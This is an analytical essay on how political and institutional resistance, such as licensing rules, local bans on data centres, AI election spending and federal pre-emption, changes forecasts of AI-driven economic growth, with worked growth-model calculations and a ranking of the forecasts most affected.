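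A government can compete in military AI and still restrict civilian uses. China did both in 2022, when its supreme court said that AI could assist judges but not decide cases, and its health authorities barred AI from generating prescriptions automatically. The United States could reserve the same work for people without falling behind China.

Military AI alone adds little to growth. If defence and its suppliers make up 5 percent of an economy and grow at 30 percent a year, while everything else grows at 2 percent, total growth is only 3.4 percent at first.

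Rivalry matters more over longer periods, because a bigger economy can pay for bigger armed forces. If two countries start out equal and one grows at 2 percent a year while the other grows at 10, the second economy will be about three times the size of the first after 15 years. A government that expected this would have good reason to open its factories, shipyards and power plants to AI, but less reason to let AI conduct therapy or argue in court. The pressure may still take decades to work. The Soviet Union, with a much smaller economy, kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons for a generation. Rivalry is thus a strong reason not to expect a lasting worldwide ban, but a weak reason to expect protected services to open up within 15 years.

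### One permissive jurisdiction

World growth could also speed up if a single region let AI do nearly everything. Suppose a region with 5 percent of world output grows at 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. The ratio of the region's output to everyone else's starts at 5/95 and rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year, so the region produces as much as the rest of the world after 12.6 years. World growth is 0.30s + 0.03(1 − s), where s is the region's share of world output. It passes 10 percent when s reaches 26 percent, after about eight years.

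| Years from the start | Region's share of world output | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 14% | 6.9% |
| 8.1 | 26% | 10% |
| 12.6 | 50% | 16.5% |
| 20 | 85% | 26% |

This arithmetic is the best support for Davidson's claim that one country without the usual barriers would be enough. But the claim is demanding for a forecast about the 2030s. The eight years begin when the region starts growing at 30 percent, which no economy of that size has done, so world growth could pass 10 percent by 2035 only if the boom began in about 2027. The region is also assumed to start with 5 percent of world output, which is more than Germany or California produces. The United Arab Emirates, which produces about half a percent, would need 18 years of 30 percent growth to lift world growth above 10 percent.

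The calculation also assumes that nothing outside the region affects its growth. Three changes to the example show how much depends on that.

| Change to the example | Years until the region has half of world output | Years until world growth passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Trade barriers cut the region's growth to 20% | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Shortages of chips or energy cut its growth to 10% after year 5 | 32 | Never |
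| Firms and workers producing 1% of the rest's output move in each year | 9.7 | 5.6 |

Trade barriers do the most damage when they stop the region from buying what it needs. A region that cannot export can still use its robots to build more factories at home, as long as it can get minerals, machine tools and chips. Chips are a weak point because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Outsiders would find it harder to cut off energy, but the region would also struggle to expand its supply fast enough. After 12.6 years at 30 percent growth, the region's output would be almost 28 times as large. Even if it used 80 percent less electricity per unit of output, it would need more than five times as much electricity as before.

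Migration speeds up the result, mainly by bringing in companies and their capital. Workers add less if machines already do most of the work.

The region must also stay permissive for a decade or more, while AI changes the lives of its voters. Texas, which has let driverless trucks operate, may not. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that costs the state a projected $3.3 billion. Special economic zones, like those in *AI 2027*, have the same weakness, because the government that creates them can close them.

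The argument is strongest if the permissive region is the United States or China, since either is large enough to lift world growth above 10 percent almost at once or within a few years. But each has many opponents of AI or many restrictions of its own.

### Consumers who use AI directly

A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash does not need a licensing board's permission. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the organization's researchers Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman said they expect new abilities to spread very quickly because people already have the apps on their phones. A company can add a feature and tell every user the next day. Ride-hailing companies won over customers before officials acted, and a chatbot company can do the same without recruiting drivers. Direct use of chatbots also creates voters who would object to a law that took them away.

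But many valuable services require a final step that only a licensed person can perform. A chatbot can tell a patient which antibiotic doctors usually prescribe, but the pharmacist still needs a prescription. It can help a company prepare its accounts but cannot sign the audit. Health insurers also generally pay only for care from licensed providers, so a patient who avoids the doctor may have to pay the full cost of any care that follows.

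Liability is another limit. Patients can sue a doctor who makes a careless mistake, and the doctor usually carries insurance, but a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may have trouble recovering anything. Erdil and Besiroglu list fear of legal liability as one reason AI may not be allowed to work unsupervised, even on tasks it could automate. AI companies fear liability too. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from using its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Chatbots still answered such questions, so the policy protected the company more than it deterred people from asking.

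One speaker on the Epoch AI podcast expects people to keep paying a human who approves work done entirely by AI, until a cheaper service undercuts that person. This is plausible in software, but in a licensed profession the cheaper service also needs someone with a licence, who is responsible for the mistakes and can sign only a limited number of cases.

Even successful direct use of AI may add little to measured GDP growth. Suppose a household writes a will with a $20 chatbot subscription instead of paying a lawyer $400. The household saves $380, but the lawyer's sales fall by $400. GDP rises only if the lawyer finds other productive work, or if statisticians treat the chatbot's will as the same product at a lower price. A forecaster can therefore expect this route to benefit consumers greatly without raising the GDP growth forecast much.

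### Research inside AI companies

AI companies can automate their own research without permission from a professional body or a legislature. No state requires a licence to write code or design a model, and few software engineers belong to unions. If automated research produced much better AI, the rest of the economy would gain more from allowing its use, and the pressure to relax existing rules would grow.

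AI companies still need places to build data centres. Sevilla and Edelman expect few delays in getting people to use AI, and expect slowdowns mostly in infrastructure and training, where local opposition has since grown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and the industry lost 40. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright. Four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI campuses under construction are designed for a gigawatt or more, at least 40 times that limit.

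The ballot results overstate how much of the country is closed to data centres, because measures reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Some of the measures in Illinois were also only advisory. But opposition extends beyond a few towns. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio already has more than 200, so familiarity has not made most Ohioans accept them.

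Suppose that local bans and slow power connections reduce the growth of a company's computing power from tripling each year to doubling. An 81-fold increase then takes 6.3 years instead of four. This delay of about two years matters for a forecast about 2030 but hardly at all for one about 2050.

How much opponents can slow AI research by withholding permits and electricity depends on whether better methods need ever more computing power. In the Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman think they do, because researchers have to test their ideas in many large experiments. If growth in computing power fell to a tenth of its present rate, they would expect progress in methods to fall to about a tenth as well. In that case, whoever controls permits and electricity has considerable influence over AI research. But they are unsure. If automated researchers could make rapid progress with the computers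 a company already owns, a county board would have no way to slow them.

Better AI won't raise GDP much until it reaches the rest of the economy. Sevilla and Edelman cite an estimate that Americans spend about 30 percent of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely. One of them suggests that automating these tasks over a decade could bring growth of up to 10 percent a year, but not 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for bottlenecks gives a similar result. With 70 percent of tasks left to people and ρ at −1, unlimited machine output on the other 30 percent doubles total output. If the doubling takes ten years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth.

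However, those remote tasks include much of law, accounting and public administration, so the rules for these fields would have to loosen too. Sevilla and Edelman say the podcast's central forecast, growth of 10 percent a year by 2035, deliberately leaves out political responses. They expect AI to become a dominant election issue, perhaps before 2030.

### Election spending in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates). It started with about $100 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Marc Andreessen and his firm's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The network supports light regulation and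 a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), it also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

Some AI money supports stronger safeguards through a rival network, Public First. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

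Stan reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores's defeat served as a warning to other legislators, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

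After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

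These defeats are only moderate evidence that the money was wasted, because Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and many Republicans would have lost whatever AI companies spent. Victories are an even worse measure of whether the spending worked. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that a spokesman for the cryptocurrency industry's main network claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. The network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

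Companies may also get more for their money when voters aren't paying attention. Asking a committee to change the wording of a technical standard is much easier than opposing a popular restriction on data centres just before an election. The 2026 results are a reason to doubt that money can overcome public anger, but they provide little evidence about lobbying on obscure rules.

### Federal pre-emption of state law

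AI companies could avoid many separate fights if federal law overrode state law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. But by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing such laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

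The most developed proposal came on 4 June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of frameworks in Congress. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

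Congress has not passed a general pre-emption law as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Any such law would need the agreement of a Democratic House, a Senate where a minority can usually block bills, and a Republican president. Tsebelis's theory predicts little change when veto players' policy preferences are that far apart.

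Even if Congress fully pre-empted state laws about developing AI, most of the present restrictions would remain. Software still could not prescribe drugs, and pre-emption would not rezone land for a data centre or change a dockworkers' contract. Congress would also have to override state licensing and zoning laws, and doctors, lawyers and local governments would oppose that.

Pre-emption is also risky for the companies that want it. While states decide, a company that Massachusetts turns away can start in Texas. If Congress set one strict national rule, the company would have nowhere in the country to go, as with the federal ban on supersonic flight. Repealing the rule would require the agreement of the same three players.

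### Whether policymakers will still be able to act

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) asks what happens if the AI industry becomes politically powerful before anyone knows how to regulate it. While Acemoglu and Lensman asked how fast society should adopt a technology as it learns about possible harms, Callander asks whether policymakers will still have the power to respond once they understand those harms.

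The argument is that people learn what a technology does to society mostly by using it, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry political power. If it gains enough power to block new rules before the harms become clear, policymakers will learn of them too late to act.

Slowing the AI industry's growth might not help governments regulate it. Suppose the harms become clear once AI companies make up 10 percent of the economy, but the companies can block new rules once they reach 5 percent. However slowly they grow, they will be able to block rules before the harms are clear, because both thresholds depend on their size. To change this, the government has to learn about harms earlier or make it harder for companies to turn size into political power.

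Callander suggests two ways to limit companies' political influence. A legislature could give authority over AI to an independent agency in advance, preferably a new one, so that lobbying the legislature later has less effect, though this creates a risk of regulatory capture. Or the government could shape the industry so that the companies with the most money are separate from those that employ many people and have a popular message.

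In this account, an industry's political power depends on its votes, where those votes are, its money and public sympathy. In 2026 AI companies had plenty of money but little public sympathy, and finished data centres employ few people. Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 elections, as an alarming example of market wealth becoming political power. Two years later, according to White, the industry's main network spent $154.5 million, about half of it on candidates who lost. American policymakers can evidently still regulate AI. That could change if millions of people came to depend on AI for their income or medical care and would vote to protect it.

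If the industry wins this race, it will face less resistance, and adoption will probably be faster. Winning could also lead to more harm, some of which might reduce output later.

### AI companies as incumbents

Once AI companies have products to protect, they have the same reasons as other incumbents to want rules that keep rivals out. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, drawing on the institute's analyst Adam Thierer, argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the leading companies for help and end up with safety rules that also protect those companies from competition.

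A fixed cost is enough to protect the leading AI developers from smaller competitors. If every developer must pay $10 million a year for audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends half of its revenue. Limits on the size of training runs could protect the leaders even more if companies that had already trained a large model could keep selling it.

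According to Callander, the first companies to succeed are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods. New companies may then copy those methods to avoid a political fight they would lose, leaving better approaches untried. Callander sees no benefit to society in this lock-in.

AI companies show less sign of a united front so far. The June 2026 draft would impose its audits on four leading developers, the opposite of what one would expect from a rule written to burden newcomers. OpenAI's president and Anthropic also support political networks that oppose each other. For Callander, such a split is close to the best case, because rival companies reveal information that regulators need when they lobby against each other. Anthropic's support for stricter rules could reflect concern about safety, an interest in keeping out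 competitors, or both. One test is whether the rules it supports exempt small developers, since a company trying to keep out newcomers would not want that exemption.

Established AI companies would still want hospitals, law firms and factories to buy their products, so they are likely to fight restrictions on using AI while supporting some restrictions on making it. If they succeeded at both, AI would spread through more of the economy, but with fewer sellers it would probably cost more and improve more slowly.

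## Adding resistance to the forecasts

A forecaster can add institutional resistance to a growth forecast in three ways. They can assume some tasks stay reserved for people, which suits rules that may last indefinitely. They can delay the predicted growth by some years, which suits fights that incumbents will probably lose eventually. If a decision hasn't been made yet and needs several bodies to agree, they can multiply the chances that each one does. Each method needs a starting forecast that leaves out politics, because otherwise the forecaster counts the same resistance twice.

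### Protected tasks

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy produces output Y from a range of tasks numbered from 0 to 1. If I_i is the amount of input, such as labour, that goes into task i, then

Y = A × (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where A is productivity and ρ is the negative number that, as before, measures the strength of bottlenecks. The formula for the gain from automation takes three steps.

1. Before automation, the economy has a total input of I. It produces most by spreading this evenly, so every task gets I and output is A × I.
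2. AI takes over every task except a share f and performs them in practically unlimited amounts. Because ρ is negative, an enormous input raised to the power ρ is almost zero. The automated tasks drop out of the sum and no longer limit output.
3. All the workers move to the remaining tasks, which now get I/f each. Output becomes A × (f × (I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to A × I × f^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

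Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 1/f² when ρ is −1. That gives the earlier 100-fold gain if people keep 10 percent of tasks.

Now suppose the law reserves for people a further 20 percent of all tasks, even though AI could do them. The share left to people rises to 0.3, and the gain falls to 1/0.3², or about 11-fold.

If licensing boards keep displaced workers out of the protected tasks, the formula needs a small extension. Let p be the share of protected tasks and u the share that AI cannot do. The protected tasks keep their original workers, while everyone else crowds into the tasks that AI cannot do, which get (1 − p)/u times their former input. Output rises by a factor of

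[p + u × ((1 − p)/u)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With p = 0.2, u = 0.1 and ρ = −1, the tasks that AI cannot do get eight times as many workers, but the protected tasks gain none. The sum in brackets is 0.2 + 0.1/8, or 0.2125, and output rises about 4.7-fold. *GATE* also allows for displaced workers leaving the workforce permanently, in which case output would rise only 3.3-fold.

The table shows the same calculation for milder and more severe bottlenecks. The yearly rates are calculated as if the gain takes 20 years, and they exclude growth from other causes.

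| | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep 10% of tasks | 1,000-fold (41% a year) | 100-fold (26%) | 32-fold (19%) |
| The law protects another 20%, open to all workers | 37-fold (20%) | 11-fold (13%) | 6.1-fold (9%) |
| The law protects another 20%, closed to newcomers | 18-fold (16%) | 4.7-fold (8%) | 2.2-fold (4%) |

Only the top left cell averages more than 30 percent a year. At ρ = −1, an 11-fold gain counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about nine years, and a 4.7-fold gain only if it happens in less than six. Protecting a fifth of all tasks therefore allows growth several times faster than today's but makes explosive growth much harder to reach.

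### Which value of ρ to use

The choice of ρ matters about as much as the amount of protection. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of −1.2 to −0.14 from research on how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. They think values below about −2 would prevent very large gains, but consider such values implausible.

Jones and Tonetti argue that this kind of research makes tasks look more interchangeable than they are. When wages rise, firms use more machines, partly by automating more tasks. The measured substitution includes this automation, so it is an upper limit on how well one task replaces another. Their preferred value is equivalent to a ρ of about −2.3, which would make the three gains in the table 27-fold, 5.6-fold and 2-fold.

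They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. One would expect this if cheap computing cannot replace the other things a business needs. But those computers mostly assisted people, and AI that could do whole jobs might substitute more easily for those other things.

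Korinek and colleagues choose a value equivalent to ρ = −1, so the middle column is a reasonable starting point. A forecaster who uses it should also report the right-hand column, since serious estimates fall there too.

### Limits of the formula

Real machines will not produce unlimited amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the human input on each task, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

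Protection also reduces output less when machines are limited. Suppose each automated task gets ten times its former input instead of an unlimited amount, with ρ still at −1. Output then rises 10-fold without protected tasks, 6.3-fold with them, and 3.5-fold if newcomers cannot enter the protected tasks. Protecting a fifth of tasks reduces output by about 38 percent, compared with 89 percent when machines are unlimited. Someone who expects modest AI should therefore expect the same licensing rules to matter less.

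Nobody knows the right value of f either. Erdil and Besiroglu see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25 percent. They apply the same formula to safety rules, since requiring human involvement in important decisions also leaves tasks to people. They accept that such requirements could quite plausibly block explosive growth if f were 25 percent and ρ were about −2, although they regard both values as unfavourable. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of ρ even lower than −2.

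To estimate how much the law adds to f, a forecaster has to count tasks rather than job titles. The law does not reserve most of what a doctor or lawyer does, and AI may be unable to do some of the work it does reserve. The estimate also depends on how much human time a rule requires. Suppose a fifth of all tasks need a professional's approval, and approving takes 5 percent of the time the task used to take. This adds only 0.01 to f, and at ρ = −1 output still rises 83-fold. If the professional must do the whole task again, output rises 11-fold.

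The formula also treats all tasks as equally important. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by using shares of spending. If machines can do unlimited amounts of the work that makes up a share s of spending, and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(1/ρ). Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP. If machines could do all of it in unlimited amounts, output would rise by 50 percent at ρ = −1, and by less than 20 percent at their own value of ρ.

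The same formula can be applied to an extreme version of Andreessen's argument, in which the law keeps AI completely out of health care, education and housing. With those sectors at 40 percent of spending, unlimited output everywhere else would raise total output 2.5-fold, or 4.7 percent a year over 20 years. Actual law is looser, so this is a lower limit on the gain from unlimited machines, not a forecast.

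Finally, the formula gives the size of the gain but not its timing. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so a steady pace of automation produces slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. Protected tasks could have the same effect. If a country repealed its protections after automating everything else, output would rise from 11 times its original level to 100 times, or about 25 percent a year if spread over ten years. A forecaster should therefore treat the output lost to protection as permanent only if there is good reason to think the protection will last.

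### Delay

Many forecasts give the chance that an event will happen by some date. A delay lowers that chance because an event that would have happened shortly before the deadline now happens after it. If the chance is spread evenly over the period before the deadline, the share lost equals the length of the delay divided by the length of the period.

A short delay can reduce a near-dated forecast by a larger proportion than a long delay reduces a distant one. Suppose a forecast gives explosive growth a 60 percent chance by 2100, spread evenly over 2030–2100. A 15-year delay pushes explosive growth that would have arrived after 2085 past the deadline, so the chance falls by about a fifth, to 60 × 55/70, or 47 percent. Now suppose a forecast gives very fast growth a 20 percent chance by 2035, spread evenly over 2027–2035. A five-year delay cuts that chance by almost two-thirds, to 20 × 3/8,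 or 7.5 percent.

Both delays are within the historical range for individual industries and occupations. A forecaster who applies either delay to the whole economy assumes that most of the growth depends on uses that somebody can block.

Few forecasters spread a probability evenly across the years. Someone who expects AI to improve every year will put more of the chance near the end of the period, so a delay pushes more of it past the end. If the yearly chance in the second forecast starts at zero in 2027 and rises steadily, the five-year delay leaves less than 3 percent instead of 7.5. In the first forecast, someone might instead expect explosive growth by 2060 or not at all. A 15-year delay would then leave the 60 percent unchanged, because the latest date would move only to 2075.

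The length of the delay is uncertain too, and using its average can mislead. Suppose resistance is equally likely to cause no delay or a ten-year delay. The chance for 2035 stays at 20 percent in the first case and drops to zero in the second, so the correct forecast is 10 percent. Using the average delay of five years would give 7.5 percent.

Delays with different causes often overlap. If a hospital needs six years to reorganise around an AI system and a legal fight over the system takes five, the hospital may do both at once and finish in six years. Adding the two delays gives 11 years, which would be right only if the hospital waited for the legal fight to end before it started to reorganise. Some hospitals might wait if preparation is expensive.

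### Several vetoes

Suppose a use of AI needs approval from a legislature, a governor, a licensing board, an insurer and a court, and each approves with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the use will probably be blocked even though each body is likely to approve it.

The five bodies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. The same accident could alarm all of them, the same lobby may be pressing them, and approval by one may reassure the next. For example, the political climate might have a 75 percent chance of being calm, in which case each body independently agrees 95 percent of the time, and a 25 percent chance of being hostile, in which case each agrees only 35 percent of the time. Each body's overall chance of agreeing is still 80 percent, but the chance that all five agree is now 58 percent.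 If all five always decided alike, it would be 80 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against treating the obstacles to explosive growth as independent, since several of them depend on how severe bottlenecks are.

Dependence can also make the chance that all five agree lower than 33 percent, for example if a governor opposes a bill because a legislature controlled by a rival party supports it. A board that accepts whatever the legislature and governor accept is absorbed, in Tsebelis's term, so including it at 0.8 wrongly lowers the estimate.

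A refusal is rarely final. If supporters with a 33 percent chance of success try again every two years, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 86 percent. The vetoes would then delay the change by about four years on average, not block it permanently. Real attempts are less independent, since many of the same people and groups will still be there two years later.

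Where the law already allows a use of AI, opponents need the same five bodies to agree to ban it. Multiplying the same probabilities gives them a 33 percent chance of success. A long list of veto points therefore lowers a forecast only for uses that need permission.

The forecast also depends on whether a company needs approval from every body on the list or only one. If a company can start in any of five states, and each independently agrees with probability 0.8, at least one is almost certain to agree. Multiplying the five probabilities would instead give the chance that all five agree.

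### Where adoption is already low

Double counting is most likely in forecasts that already include a low adoption rate, such as Acemoglu's estimate, in which firms automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. Suppose the law protects 20 percent of the exposed tasks from automation. Subtracting 20 from 23 leaves 3 percent, but this is right only if firms would otherwise have automated every protected task.

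If protected tasks are as likely as any others to be profitable to automate, protection rules out a fifth of the 23 percent, and firms automate 18.4 percent. The productivity gain over the decade falls from about 0.7 to 0.56 percent. If the protected tasks would all have been too expensive to automate, the forecast doesn't change. The effect depends on the profession. High fees make automation more profitable in medicine and law, so protection there may rule out a larger share of the profitable tasks than of tasks overall.

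The diffusion rates in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios need the same care. A user who bases a rate on how slowly hospitals or schools adopted earlier technologies has probably included some political resistance unintentionally. It is safer to estimate how fast AI would diffuse if every use were legal, record that estimate, and then reduce it to account for resistance.

The three methods can overlap. A single forecast might represent a licensing rule as a protected task, a five-year delay and an uncertain vote in the legislature. A forecaster can combine them by using the vote to estimate how long the rule will last and treating the task as protected until then.

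### Fast growth in the near future

Adding resistance most changes the forecasts of very fast growth in the whole economy by about 2035. For these forecasts, delay matters much more than whether protection is permanent, because a rule that lasts ten years has the same effect on growth in 2035 as one that lasts forever.

Even a short delay in diffusion would remove much of the GDP gain by 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If diffusion stood still for one year and then followed the same curve, it would reach 42 percent by the start of 2030, about the same as in the substantial scenario, instead of 60 percent. After a two-year standstill, it would reach 25 percent. In their simplified equations, the effect on GDP is roughly proportional to diffusion, so the gain of 32 percent by 2030 would shrink to about 21 percent after a one-year standstill and 13 percent after two years.

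However, licensing boards could not come close to causing a standstill in every kind of office work. If the standstill affected only a quarter of the relevant tasks, average diffusion would be about 55 percent, and GDP would still rise by about 30 percent. The forecast changes a lot only if resistance is broad or if growth depends heavily on the protected work.

Incumbent resistance is more likely to keep growth below a forecast when the forecast is high. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit everything else. An economy could probably grow at 5 percent for some years while its hospitals and courts changed slowly. Growth of 15 or 30 percent would require most of the economy to change at once, including the parts where incumbents are strongest.

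### Explosive growth by 2100

For forecasts that run to 2100, whether resistance ends matters more than when. The 15-year delay cut an invented 60 percent chance of explosive growth to 47 percent. Adding a 10 percent chance that most of the world protects enough tasks to prevent such growth for the rest of the century lowers the figure to 42 percent.

Simulations by Jones and Tonetti show how much a small permanent exception to automation could matter. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people must always perform 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about half a percent a year. In a second version, based on the slower progress of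 American business as a whole, the two cases look the same for about 75 years.

They also ask what would have happened if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950. By their estimate, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because better machines would have improved only the tasks already automated. With more severe bottlenecks, the figure is 57 percent. Both figures are rough because they depend on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms had automated and when, but the pattern is useful. In most industries where the imagined freeze began in 1987 instead, it eliminated a smaller share of growth, partly because the losses had less time to build up.

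No government could enforce a freeze like this everywhere, and a single large permissive country might be enough to undo its effect on world growth. This is the main reason explosive growth by 2100 ranks second, not first. Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds already allow for regulation, so taking a further fifth off them would count much of the same resistance twice.

### Faster AI research

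Some forecasts predict only that AI will speed up AI research, which doesn't require a licensing board's approval. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), companies already report that AI makes their internal research faster.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) open *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* with a passage conceding that regulation could easily slow AI in medicine and law, but arguing that this hardly matters because automated researchers could soon solve the remaining problems themselves. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the full analysis in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

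If that is right, incumbents could protect nearly everything outside AI research without preventing an explosion in technology. But GDP would still depend on the usual permissions. A new medicine, for example, adds nothing to output until regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it.

Korinek and colleagues find a far smaller effect from research. Even in their extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference probably comes more from their assumptions than from disagreement between economists. In the scenarios, better ideas do not lead to more automation, and physical tasks slow research, so Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound.

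The obstacles to faster AI research are mostly technical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies limits on computing power for experiments and on training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that many weaker researchers may not replace a brilliant one. It rejects the assumption that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models. If AI cannot do some research tasks, those tasks would limit progress just as protected tasks would, but changing the law would not remove the limit.

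Delay matters more than permanent protection here, and it comes mainly from permits and electricity for data centres. If a 20 percent chance is spread evenly over 2027–2035, a one-year delay reduces it to 17.5 percent and a two-year delay to 15 percent. The two-year delay would remove a quarter of the chance, a slightly larger share than the 15-year delay removed from the forecast for 2100. The second and third places in the ranking are close, and their order depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere.

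Governments could matter more than local opponents. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends finding out how far companies have automated their research as the first priority. A government that wanted to slow the process would need this information first, though having it would not amount to a veto.

### Expert surveys

Survey forecasts should change little, because Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider regulation and social norms. Resistance could also remove only a fairly small amount of growth. The median economist in the survey expects growth of 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with 1.3 and 1.6 percent in the two other long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues include. Suppose AI explains the whole gap of about one percentage point, and the economists overlooked resistance that would remove a fifth of it. Their forecast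 would fall from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

Permanent protection affects the forecast for the late 2040s more than delay does. Delay could even raise that forecast, since growth that resistance pushed back from the 2030s may fall within the five years the survey question covers. Delay matters more for 2025–2029, but the economists expect so little extra growth by then that there is little to postpone.

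The survey's upper-end forecasts are more sensitive to resistance than its median. When Karger and colleagues pool the economists' answers for rapid progress, the result is a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed about 8.4 percent. Anyone who relies on that possibility should test it as they would any other forecast of very fast growth.

### Low task-based estimates

Adding resistance changes the low estimates least. Most of them cover about ten years, so delay matters more than permanent protection, but neither makes much difference. If the law blocked a fifth of the automation that Acemoglu expects, productivity growth would fall by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point a year. Karger and colleagues cite a similarly low estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, in which AI raises GDP by 1.5 percent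 by 2035. Even if resistance removed that entire gain, annual growth would be only about 0.15 percentage points lower.

This does not make the low estimates more accurate than the others. If AI becomes cheap and capable enough that firms want it for most exposed tasks, these estimates will have the wrong adoption rate, and resistance will matter much more.

### The ranking

The ranking is based on the percentage by which resistance lowers each headline figure, whether that figure is a probability or a growth rate. These percentages come from the invented examples above and from Acemoglu's estimate, so the order is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

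| Place | Forecast | What matters more | Example of the change | Assumption that would overturn its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very fast growth across the economy by about 2035 | Delay | A five-year delay cuts a 20% chance to 7.5% | Most of the growth comes from work that needs nobody's permission |
| 2 | Explosive growth by 2100 | Permanent protection | A 60% chance falls to 47% with a 15-year delay, and to 42% with a 10% risk of lasting protection | A large permissive economy starts early and stays open, so resistance elsewhere hardly matters |
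| 3 | Faster AI research alone | Delay | A one-year delay cuts a 20% chance to 17.5% | Research needs ever more computing power, and opponents block data centres in most places |
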